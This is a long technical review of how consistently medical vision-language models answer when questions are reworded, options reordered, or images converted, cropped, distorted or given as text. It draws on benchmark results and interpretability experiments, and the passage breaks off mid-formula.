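The flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer. With $M(q)$ for the model's answer to question $q$, $P(q)$ for the set of its rewordings and $N$ for the number of questions, it is

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{there is a } p\in P(q)\text{ with } M(p)\neq M(q)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The per-paraphrase flip rate is the share of single rewordings that change the answer. If a question has four rewordings and one of them changes the answer, the question counts as 100% towards the flip rate and 25% towards the per-paraphrase rate.

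Sadanandan and Behzadan define the flip rate with this formula, but their main results are per-paraphrase rates:

| Model | Boston | Spain | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | – | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | – |

Two versions of MedGemma-4B with extra training for consistency changed fewer answers on the Boston images, at 3.3% and 4.2%. Larger or newer models were not reliably more consistent. MedGemma-27B, which is about seven times as large, and MedGemma-1.5, the successor to MedGemma-4B, both changed more answers than MedGemma-4B on the Boston images. LLaVA-Rad has no figure for Spain because it answered "yes" to almost everything there, which would have made its flip rate misleadingly low.

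A rate of 6.7% sounds tolerable, but it describes one rewording, and the Boston questions have 2.7 rewordings each on average. If each rewording had an independent 6.7% chance of changing the answer, the share of questions with at least one change would be

$$1-(1-0.067)^{2.7}\approx 17\%$$

So about one question in six would get contradictory answers, though the number depends on how the changes are spread across questions. The flip rate would be close to 7% if the changes always fell on the same few questions, and about 18% if no question had more than one change.

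An analysis of MedGemma-4B by number of rewordings suggests that the changes do cluster somewhat. Its per-paraphrase rate in that analysis was 4.8%:

| Rewordings per question | Flip rate if changes were independent | Flip rate found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 18.2% |

One would expect this if "yes" and "no" are nearly tied for some questions, so that almost any rewording can change the answer. As with plain repeats, the result is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts.

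For questions about the presence of a finding, Sadanandan and Behzadan report a flip rate of 18.2% for MedGemma-4B, close to the estimate of 17%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 18.2% comes from 2,499 presence questions and must belong to an earlier version of the benchmark; the current Boston set has only 956. On the 2,499 questions, MedGemma-27B had a flip rate of 9.4% and looked twice as stable as the smaller model, but in the newer results it is the less stable of the two, so models can be safely compared only within a single table.

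### How the choice of questions changes the rate

The choice of questions can matter even more than the way of counting. In addition to the benchmark itself, two companion papers give flip rates for MedGemma-4B on smaller sets. One is by Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, and the other by Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*. Together the three papers give this range for one model:

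| Set of questions | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Boston, 4,407 questions | 15.6% |
| Boston, 158 yes-or-no questions with known answers | 14.6% |
| Boston, 98 questions with five rewordings each | 42.9% |
| Spain, 250 questions, half with the finding present | 13.6% |
| Spain, 3,812 questions | 42.4% |
| Spain, a "flip bank" of 861 questions | 81.7% |

A set chosen because its answers tend to flip will have a high flip rate by construction, so it cannot show how often a clinician would meet the problem. It is useful for studying why answers change or for comparing a model before and after a repair. The 42.9% figure may also be high because its rewordings included negation patterns, which GPT-5-mini later rejected in most cases.

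The same caution applies to GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the only general-purpose models in PSF-Med. They changed their answers on 19.3% and 22.8% of rewordings, respectively, but Sadanandan and Behzadan tested them only on the 500 hardest Boston questions, selected by how many models had flipped on them. These rates therefore can't be compared with MedGemma-4B's 6.7%. It is also hard to say how much the selection inflated them, because models mostly flip on different questions (the average correlation between two models was only 0.07). For the same reason, a hospital can't assume that the questions on which one model flips will expose another model's weaknesses.

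### Which rewordings cause trouble

In PSF-Med, replacing a term with a synonym, such as "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged heart", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Rearranging the sentence changed 10% to 15%. Changing how the question framed the presence or absence of a finding had the largest effect, changing 25% to 35% of answers. For example, a question might ask whether the film shows "any sign of" pneumonia instead of whether the patient has it.

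These rates probably come from an earlier version of the benchmark too, because MedGemma-4B's rates of 7.2% for synonyms, 12.1% for rearranged sentences and 28.4% for framing are all above its current overall rate of 6.7%. The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Some of the changed answers may also be reasonable, since "any sign of pneumonia" arguably sets a lower bar than "pneumonia". A changed answer is harder to defend when the rewording only replaces a word with a synonym.

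Testers can't use similarity scores to find the rewordings that change a model's answer. An embedding model trained on clinical text gave question pairs with changed answers an average similarity of 0.966, and the other pairs 0.969. The difference is statistically significant because the sample is large, but it is far too small to be useful for screening.

### What changes inside the model

To find out why framing matters so much, Sadanandan and Behzadan looked at MedGemma-4B's internal calculations. The model passes its tokens through 34 successive layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which are the intermediate results. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many of them.

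A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few patterns from a large stock. The patterns are called features. In simplified form, it calculates

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $f$ gives the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to match $x$ while keeping nearly all the entries of $f$ at zero, which makes each active feature more likely to stand for something recognisable. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a ready-made autoencoder from Google for layer 17. About 77 of its 16,384 features are active for a typical token, and its reconstruction misses about half a percent of the variation in the activations.

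They then collected 158 cases in which a rewording had clearly reversed MedGemma-4B's answer, and compared the features for the two wordings at the last token before the answer. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most. In the companion paper on fine-tuning, Sadanandan and Behzadan work through one case about a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung:

| | "Is there pleural effusion?" | "Is pleural fluid present?" |
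|---|---|---|
| Strength of feature 3818 | 0 | 268 |
| Logit of "yes" minus logit of "no" | 8.75 | −0.625 |
| Chance of "yes" at temperature 1 | over 99.9% | 35% |

This shows only that the feature and the answer changed together. To test for cause and effect, they used a method called patching. They ran the second wording, subtracted the change in feature 3818 from the activations at layer 17, and let the model finish its calculation:

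$$x_{\text{patched}}=x_{\text{reworded}}-\Delta f_{3818}\,w_{3818}$$

where $\Delta f_{3818}$ is the change in the feature's strength and $w_{3818}$ is its pattern of activations. The margin of "yes" over "no" rose from −0.625 to 2.0, which is an 88% chance of "yes". Patching this one feature had therefore recovered 28% of the lost margin and restored the original answer. Ten randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average.

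Over all 158 cases, patching recovered 45% of the margin on average but restored the original answer in only 23 (15%). An answer reverts only when the margin crosses zero, so partial recovery can leave it unchanged. For example, if a rewording moves the margin from 1 to −3, recovering 45% of the difference brings it to −1.2, and the answer is still "no". In 43 cases the patch recovered less than a quarter of the margin. As a check, Sadanandan and Behzadan also patched 158 pairs whose answers had agreed, and the margin moved by only 0.03 on average.

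So the feature does influence the answer, but what it represents is much less clear. The benchmark paper interprets it as a response to formal language. It reports a strength of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?", 23 for "Big heart?", and 50 or below for "Does this show X?" The companion paper, however, reports 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and explicitly rejects the formality explanation. It proposes that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about exclusion, because the strength was zero for "Can you exclude pneumothorax?"

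Neither account fits the worked example, where both questions ask about presence in similarly formal terms, yet the feature's activation went from 0 to 268. Some of the companion paper's other pairs contradict the formality explanation. In one, the feature was inactive for "Is there evidence of mass?" and active for "Can you see a tumor?"

More than half of the average change in margin comes from some other source, and the analysis covers only one layer of one small model. The image may be part of the explanation. On 200 Spanish X-rays for which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding, MedGemma-4B directed 41% less attention to the correct region when its answer changed than when it stayed the same. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a model uses, so this result is at most suggestive.

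### Reversing the answer options

A tester can also keep the wording and change only the order of the answer options. This avoids disputes over whether the new version means the same thing, because changing "A) Pneumonia, B) No Pneumonia" to "A) No Pneumonia, B) Pneumonia" doesn't change the question.

McLaughlin and colleagues did this with two general-purpose open models, Gemma 3 and LLaVA, and their medically fine-tuned counterparts, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med. The models had to recognise brain tumours on MRI scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in skin photographs and invasive cancer in breast tissue. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without, and each model answered six prompts about every image at temperature zero.

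MedGemma got 56 of the 100 pneumonia images right when "Pneumonia" came first and 75 when "No Pneumonia" came first. The published scores imply that it made no false alarms in either order, but missed 44 of the 50 pneumonias in the first order and 25 in the second.

LLaVA-Med's accuracy was 50% with all six prompts, even though its answers for all 100 patients changed with the format of the question. Its scores show that it called every image negative in the two multiple-choice formats and every image positive in the other four, so the X-ray had no effect on its answers.

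McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning does not reliably make models more robust. Their results support that, but do not show that fine-tuning causes the fragility. LLaVA, which has no medical training, went from 50 to 60 correct answers when the order of options changed, and Gemma's refusals varied more than any of MedGemma's results. Some of the study's six prompts also differ in content, since one lists the signs of pneumonia to look for.

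Larger and newer models are sensitive to order as well, though mostly less so. In August 2026, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, gave four models brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had a glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere. The models could also answer "unsure", and the researchers counted any move between the three answers as a change. They tested two types of scan separately, which gives two rates for each model:

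| Model | After one rewording | After reversing the options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% and 8.9% | 5.6% and 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3% and 11.1% | 6.7% and 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.9% and 5.6% | 14.4% and 16.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 19.3% and 27.8% | 59.1% and 67.8% |

The lowest rates represent only a handful of patients. Even at temperature zero, some of those answers might have changed if the same question had been repeated unaltered, so the low rates mean little without that comparison. MedGemma-27B's rates are far too high to be explained this way. On one type of scan, its negative flip rate was 55.8%, meaning that this share of its originally correct answers became wrong or "unsure" after the answer options changed places.

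Khoramfar and colleagues also found the effect in a different task, grading gliomas in 100 other patients. Reversing the options changed 3% to 12% of GPT-5.4's answers and 6% to 15% of Qwen's. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these rewording tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and MedGemma 2 still need to be tested in the same way.

### When accuracy falls and when it holds

Inconsistent answers sometimes affect a model's average score. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing or Guessing?*, built a dataset called RoMed from three older collections of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans and tissue slides. It has 144,000 questions, with changes to single words, sentence structure and the way a question expresses its meaning. One medical model described each image, another reasoned about the original question and answer, and GPT-4o used both outputs to write the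 new questions and their answers.

LLaVA-Med did much worse on the reworded questions. For the version built on the StableLM language model, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 75.4% to 61.9% in the radiology collection VQA-RAD and from 89.5% to 68.4% in the pathology collection PathVQA. On open questions in VQA-RAD, its recall (roughly the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's answer) fell from 51.6% to 26.5%.

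Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to training that taught the model the phrasing of the questions instead of their medical content. That is plausible, since LLaVA-Med had trained on questions from the same collections in their original style. But GPT-4o both wrote the new questions and did the final check on them. It checked whether each new question needed the same medical knowledge as the original, and two questions can pass that test but have different answers for some images. Scores would also fall if some of the new questions were harder or had wrong reference answers.

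Their two measures of consistency are also difficult to use. They group each question with its rewordings and calculate the mean absolute deviation and the coefficient of variation of the answers in the group:

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i-\mu|,\qquad \mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the answers and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A group with three right and one wrong has a coefficient of variation of 58%, while a group with one right and three wrong has 173%, although both contain one odd answer out of four. The measure therefore mixes inconsistency with inaccuracy. The mean absolute deviation does not have this fault, but for scores between 0 and 1 it can never exceed 50%, and Jiang and colleagues report values up to 58.6%. They must have calculated it in some way that the formula does not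 describe. A flip rate is easier to interpret and to check.

In the pathology study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy held steady even though rewording the question changed 8% to 23% of answers. The share rose to 25% when they also varied the sentence introducing the question or added a line giving the model a role. SlideChat, the most stable of the four systems, changed a quarter of its answers when only the introductory sentence varied.

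Gains and losses can cancel out especially easily when a model's answers depend little on the image, and Zhang and colleagues found signs of this weak dependence in SlideChat. In a separate test, it answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. Its underlying language model, without SlideChat's training, scored 43.5%, barely above the 40.7% from always choosing the most common letter. SlideChat had evidently learned patterns in the questions and options. Moving the correct option to a different letter significantly lowered its accuracy, and replacing that option with "none of the above" lowered it to below 40.7%.

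Research on text-only medical models also often reports average performance without showing how many individual answers changed. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, averaged performance over many texts after adding typing errors, replacing words with others that sound alike, and deleting words. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 conditions, and Joshi concludes that language models are notably robust to such variation. Deleting words can also remove information needed for the answer, in which case a changed answer may be correct.

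A laboratory can avoid the wording problem if its task never varies and clinicians don't need to ask their own questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CONCH's image features to distinguish subtypes of lung and kidney cancer. The classifier needs no question, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of CONCH with written descriptions.

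## Altering the image without altering the finding

Even if every clinician asks the same question in the same words, two copies of one scan can reach the model with different pixels. Hospital software converts the file, a clinician may crop it or take a screenshot, and the vendor's server may shrink it. A model should give the same answer despite these changes, as long as the finding remains visible.

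### From the scanner to the model

Scanners save images in a format called DICOM, which uses 12 to 16 bits per pixel, according to *ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in radiology. Twelve bits allow 4,096 shades of grey, while an ordinary JPEG or PNG has 256. OpenAI's guide to image input lists JPEG, PNG, WEBP and GIF as accepted file types, but not DICOM. Somebody therefore has to convert the scan first and choose which differences in brightness to keep.

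For CT scans, this choice is called the window. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. A window with centre $c$ and width $w$ turns a density $h$ into the grey level

$$g=255\cdot\frac{h-(c-w/2)}{w}$$

and shows everything below the window as black and everything above it as white. Suppose a scan shows fluid at 10 units next to blood at 50. The first two windows below come from *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), and the third from Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025):

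| Window | Centre and width | Grey level of fluid | Grey level of blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | −600 and 1,500 | 231 | 238 |
| Central chest | 40 and 400 | 108 | 134 |
| Brain | 40 and 80 | 32 | 159 |

Fluid and blood look almost the same in the lung window of a CT scan but very different in the brain window. Google trained MedGemma on CT images that combined three windows, one each in the red, green and blue channels. An ordinary grey CT image therefore differs from the ones the model learned from, even if a radiologist could read it easily.

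Conversion programs differ in other ways too. *MIRROR* (2026) lists two further steps: rescaling the stored numbers to Hounsfield units, and inverting images that the scanner saved as negatives. The program behind *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a model for detecting fractures, applies the window directly to the stored numbers. This may be harmless for plain X-rays, but many CT files store each density with 1,024 added. Without rescaling, the central chest window would turn all soft tissue white. *Zero-shot large vision-language model prompting for automated bone identification* (2026) describes a program that stretches the greys until the brightest pixel in each image is white. Cropping out a bright metal marker can then change the brightness of the bones.

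The other common changes are easier to picture, but each can also remove the finding if it goes too far:

| Change | Usually harmless | No longer equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | A large pneumonia on a smaller image | A fracture line narrower than one pixel |
| Cropping | Removing the black border | Cutting off the edge of a lung |
| JPEG compression | Slight loss of texture | Tiny calcium deposits blurred away |
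| Rotation | A film tilted by two degrees | A corner containing the finding cut off |
| Choice of slices | Leaving out slices without the lesion | Leaving out the slices that show it |
| Overlaid text | The patient's position in a corner | An arrow pointing to the finding |

Selecting slices needs particular care because a CT or MRI scan can have hundreds of them. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* took one slice every 5 mm and left out the first and last tenth of the scan. A 4 mm nodule could fall between two selected slices, and missing it would not be the model's error. Screenshots also need care because they capture any measurements or arrows a radiologist has drawn in the viewing software.

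### How small changes reach the tokens

GPT-6 Astra divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A small nodule between pixels 102 and 122 from the left edge would lie entirely inside the patch that covers pixels 96 to 127. If a clinician crops 16 pixels off the left side, the nodule moves to pixels 86 to 106 and straddles two patches. The tokens that represent the nodule change even though its pixels do not. The model may still give the same answer, because it can combine evidence from neighbouring patches.

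Resizing affects the whole image. OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Astra imply the following for an X-ray of 3,000 by 2,500 pixels with a fracture line four pixels wide:

| Detail setting | Size after resizing | Patches | Width of the fracture line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (default) | 3,000 × 2,500 | 7,426 | 4 pixels |
| High | about 1,730 × 1,440 | 2,430 | 2.3 pixels |
| Low | 512 × 427 | 224 | 0.7 pixels |

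GPT-5.4 uses the "high" setting by default, so a hospital that moved from it to GPT-6 Astra without changing its settings would start sending a much larger image. Anthropic's resizing code uses a 28-pixel grid and different size limits from OpenAI's, and Google's *Media resolution* guide explains how users of Gemini 4 can set the resolution separately for each image. A test record should therefore include the detail setting as well as the image file.

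Image detail settings can have a large effect on a model's score. Pola's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% on a general exam with images at the automatic setting and 65.2% at the low one. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, ran the test, and the questions were not specifically medical.

### Setting up the test

A tester should start with the alterations the hospital's own images undergo, such as a different window preset or the compression applied by a messaging app. Xian, Baker and colleagues looked at more than 50 biomedical models in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025) and found that about 31% came with no robustness tests.

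An attacker can also search for a change, often too faint to see, that reverses a particular model's answer. Researchers usually limit the search to images within a set mathematical distance of the original, but Xian and colleagues point out that images within that distance may still be unrealistic. These tests measure resistance to sabotage and are a poor guide to how often ordinary handling will change an answer.

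The next step is to apply each alteration at several strengths. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, graded theirs by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern between two versions of an image:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a small area, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two versions, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that stabilise the division. The software averages this value over many small areas, and identical images score 1. Of the five levels, the mildest spanned scores from 0.90 to 0.98 and the most severe from 0.50 to 0.59.

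This makes different alterations comparable, but it cannot show that the finding is still visible. If an alteration erased a nodule covering 0.1% of a chest X-ray and left the rest unchanged, the score would still be about 0.999, higher than at the mildest level. A slight rotation can lower the score a lot without hiding anything.

A clinician therefore has to look at the altered images. The clinician should see them without the originals or the diagnosis, mixed with unaltered ones, and at the size and brightness that the model receives, because an image that looks clear on a hospital workstation may be unreadable after conversion. If the clinician can no longer identify the finding, the image belongs in a separate test of whether the model abstains. For a large test set, clinicians can check a sample at each strength of alteration and discard the strengths at which findings start to disappear.

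Finally, the tester compares the answers case by case, because average accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed. When Khoramfar and colleagues reversed the order of the slices in 90 T2 brain scans, a common type of MRI, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 52% to 60%, but 13 patients received a different diagnosis. Ten answers went from wrong to right, while three of the 47 originally correct answers became wrong, a negative flip rate of 6.4%.

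The test should also include repeat runs on the unaltered image, to show how many answers would have changed anyway. It also needs a check that the model uses the image at all, since a model that ignores it will pass every test of this kind. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) swapped chest X-rays for ones with the opposite diagnosis but kept the accompanying text. GPT-5's accuracy, measured against the original diagnosis, fell only from 83% to 82%.

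### Small changes in handling

The most direct evidence on everyday alterations comes from *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* by Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026). In September 2026 they tested two general-purpose open models on about 200 medical questions, with images that included X-rays, CT scans, photographs of the retina and endoscopy. They multiplied the contrast and the brightness curve by factors between 0.80 and 1.25, blurred the image slightly, or rotated it by 1.5 to 4 degrees. For each image they tried variants one at a time until the answer changed or they had tried 15.

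| Alteration | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 58.3% | 51.0% |
| Slight blur | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Small rotation | 57.3% | 63.0% |

These are the shares of images for which at least one variant changed the answer, so they are much higher than the risk from a single alteration. If all images were equally fragile, a rate of 58% over 15 variants would mean that each variant changed about 6% of answers. The true figure is probably higher, because some images are more prone to changed answers than others. Jung and colleagues had also removed questions that a model could answer without the image, which makes the remaining questions more sensitive to the image.

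Random variation does not explain the changes. Jung and colleagues ran the models in a deterministic mode, and when they repeated one complete set of 1,040 outputs, all of them were identical. The study is weaker on the clinical side, because it limited the alterations by fixed numerical ranges, and a contrast change that is harmless for a large tumour might hide a faint one.

They also found that, across medical and non-medical images, a model usually wrote the same text for both versions of an image up to a word where two choices were nearly tied. In 93% of the places where the two versions led to different words, the probabilities of the top two candidates were less than 0.3 apart, compared with 12% of the places where the words agreed. But the model's certainty on the original image hardly predicted whether an alteration would change its answer. A confident answer about one version of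 a scan is therefore poor evidence that the model would give the same answer about another version.

Jung and colleagues tested newer commercial models only on physics questions with diagrams and pictures. Slight changes in exposure altered at least one answer on 9.6% of questions for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. This suggests stronger models answer more consistently, but results may differ for medical images.

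Slice order can matter as much as pixel values. Khoramfar and colleagues repeated their glioblastoma-or-metastasis test with the MRI slices in reverse order, and then in three random orders. Each cell gives the share of patients whose answer changed, first for contrast-enhanced T1 scans and then for T2 scans:

| Model | Reversed | Shuffled (average of three) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% and 14.4% | 8.5% and 12.2% |
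| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% and 21.1% | 8.8% and 18.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% and 16.7% | 13.3% and 22.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% and 48.9% | 20.1% and 52.6% |

Reversing the slices is a fairer test than shuffling them, because software can plausibly list slices in either direction, while no normal export would break up the anatomy as shuffling does. Reversing the order also affected where the models located the tumour. GPT-5.4's answer switched from one side of the brain to the other in 20.5% of T2 scans, although the reversal did not mirror any individual image. That error could be more dangerous for a patient awaiting surgery than a change in the suspected tumour type.

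### Artefacts and average accuracy

An artefact is a distortion that arises while the scanner acquires the image, for example because the patient moves. Researchers had tested single-purpose image classifiers against such distortions for years. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) applied the method to five medical vision-language models and found severe losses in performance.

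In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (2025), Cheng, Ong and colleagues tested models on 200 brain MRI scans, 200 chest X-rays and 200 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Half of each set was normal. They altered the images with noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation, at a weak strength meant to leave them interpretable and a strong one meant to make them ungradable. The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma, all of which are now old.

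Weak artefacts lowered average accuracy by 3.3% on MRI, 9.1% on OCT and 10.5% on X-rays, relative to accuracy on the original images. These losses look small partly because accuracy was already low. On the unaltered X-rays, it averaged only 60%, and guessing would have given 50%.

Some artefacts raised accuracy. Weak cropping improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's detection of brain tumours by 13.3%, perhaps because it removed empty background. Uneven brightness improved GPT-4o's by 8.9%, but Cheng and colleagues scored refusals as wrong and suspect that GPT-4o simply refused fewer questions. Either way, the artefacts changed the answers patients would have received. Weak motion on chest X-rays also raised the share of MedGemma's responses in which the reasoning contradicted the conclusion, from 20.4% to 42.7%.

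Cui and colleagues tested 40 alterations across eight types of medical image. On 500 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images (67.0%) but lost an average of 36.1 points when the images were altered. GPT-4o-mini lost about 6 points and MedGemma lost 3.1 points. The Gemini figure needs checking because the study also reports that blur, the most damaging alteration on these questions, lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and the average loss would be larger than that if it included Gemini's results. Some of the loss at the stronger levels of alteration may have occurred because the images no longer showed the finding.

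The newest model in any of these medical tests is GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

### When the model should change its answer

If an artefact hides the finding, a model should report that the image is unreadable. The models in the study by Cheng and colleagues seldom did so, flagging on average 19.4% of the strongly distorted MRI scans, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the X-rays. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise but none with strong rotation. The rotation result may be less of a failure than it seems, because a clinician can often turn the scan back and read it.

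On one set of strongly distorted MRI scans, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged poor quality in 62.9% of cases when it could answer freely, but in 5.1% when the prompt asked only for a category such as "normal" or "diseased". A hospital that wants short, structured answers should therefore include "unreadable" among the options.

Cheng and colleagues also used retinal photographs with natural artefacts, which ophthalmologists had already graded. MedGemma flagged 78% of the ungradable photographs, more than any other model. On poor but readable photographs, its accuracy was 41% lower than on good ones. But the good and poor photographs came from different patients, so some of that gap may reflect harder cases.

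Leaving out slices can hide a finding as completely as noise can. Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. A neuroradiologist who read 30 of the remaining sequences without knowing the diagnosis answered "unsure" for all of them. On the contrast-enhanced T1 scans, GPT-5.4 still named a tumour type in 26.7% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 58.9% and MedGemma-27B in 76.1%. Telling GPT-5.4 to choose "unsure" when the evidence was insufficient lowered its rate to 20.0% and did not make it answer "unsure" more often on the complete scans.

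## Giving the same finding as an image, as text or as a table

A finding can also reach the model in a different form altogether, for example when a radiologist's written report replaces the scan.

### The same question as text and as a picture

The comparison is cleanest when the picture contains only text, because both forms then hold the same information. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) presents REST, a test that gives a model each question as ordinary text, as a picture of that text, and in a mixed form with part of the question as text and part as a picture. The questions come from two collections of exam questions (one of which includes medicine), a set of school maths problems, and 150 new equation puzzles that could not have been in any model's training data.

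The main score is the render-equivalence rate (RER), the share of questions that get the same answer in all three forms. With $M$ for the model's answer and $N$ for the number of questions, it is

$$\mathrm{RER}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\mathbf{1}\big[M(q_{\text{text}})=M(q_{\text{picture}})=M(q_{\text{mixed}})\big]$$

A second score, the cross-modality failure rate (CFR), is the share of questions solved in at least one form that the model gets wrong in another. Suppose a model solves 70 questions out of 100 in all three forms, 20 in only one or two, and 10 in none. Its CFR is 20 out of 90, or 22%. Its RER is between 70% and 80%, because the model may give the same wrong answer in all three forms to some of the ten unsolved questions.

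| Model | RER | CFR | Equation puzzles solved as text | As a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 87.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8% | 21.3% | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.9% | 42.3% | 75.2% | 57.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 13.3% | 17.3% |

Most of the 15 models did better with text, though a few did better with images on some sets of questions. GPT-5-mini's remaining inconsistency may partly be ordinary variation between runs, since users cannot set its temperature. It also ran with minimal reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have helped.

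A model could fail the picture version just because it misreads the words, so van Sprang and colleagues also asked each model to transcribe the picture. The table covers only questions for which the model got every letter and digit right. Misreading explained very little. Gemma 3 4B made a transcription error on about one question in six, but its RER barely changed, from 52.3% over all questions to 53.9% without the misread ones.

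The control is imperfect, because a model that can transcribe a picture on request may still take in less of it while solving a problem. This seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Its accuracy with pictures rose from 75.2% to 85.2%, close to its score with ordinary text, when it had to write out the text before solving the puzzles. The same instruction does not help every model, and it lowered the accuracy of a small one, InternVL3-2B, from 33.3% to 9.3%.

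Image resolution matters too. In a harder version, REST+, each question appears as text and as ten images with different fonts, resolutions and colours. GPT-5-mini's RER fell to 67.6%, partly because eleven answers are less likely to all agree than three. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the questions perfectly at 200 dots per inch but only 57.4% at 50, though the researchers could still read the text at that resolution. The font made little difference.

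### What happens inside the model

Van Sprang and colleagues suspected that models answer inconsistently when they represent the same content differently as an image and as text. To test this, they gave 1,000 photographs, and the word for the main object in each, to the open models from REST. For each model, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each photograph, did the same for each word, and found the word whose average was most similar to each photograph's. The similarity score is the share of photographs that matched their own word, measured at the layer where that share was highest.

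Models with higher similarity scores also tended to have a higher RER. But this correlation comes from at most 11 models, and a generally stronger model might score higher on both measures without one causing the other. The researchers leave the question of cause open and suggest training a model to bring the two representations closer together, then checking whether its answers become more consistent.

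Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, tested cause and effect differently, by altering the models' activations directly. They used three models that accept both images and sound, and compared those two inputs rather than images and text. The multiple-choice questions came from *XModBench*, a benchmark by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025). In one type of question, the model has to recognise a film from either its poster or the sound of its trailer.

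Cho and Park trained a simple classifier to predict the model's answer (A, B, C or D) from its activations just before it writes that answer. Three directions in the activations are enough to separate four letters, and the researchers call the space they span the answer subspace. They then removed those three directions and trained a second classifier on what remained, to predict whether the image and the sound would lead to different answers. It was right 64% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

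Subtracting the average difference between images and sounds hardly affected the second classifier's accuracy, so it was predicting disagreement from something that varies from question to question, not from a constant difference between the two. This counts against the simplest version of the distance explanation, in which a fixed distance between images and other kinds of input causes the errors.

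Next, they shifted the activations by a chosen amount:

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha B\delta$$

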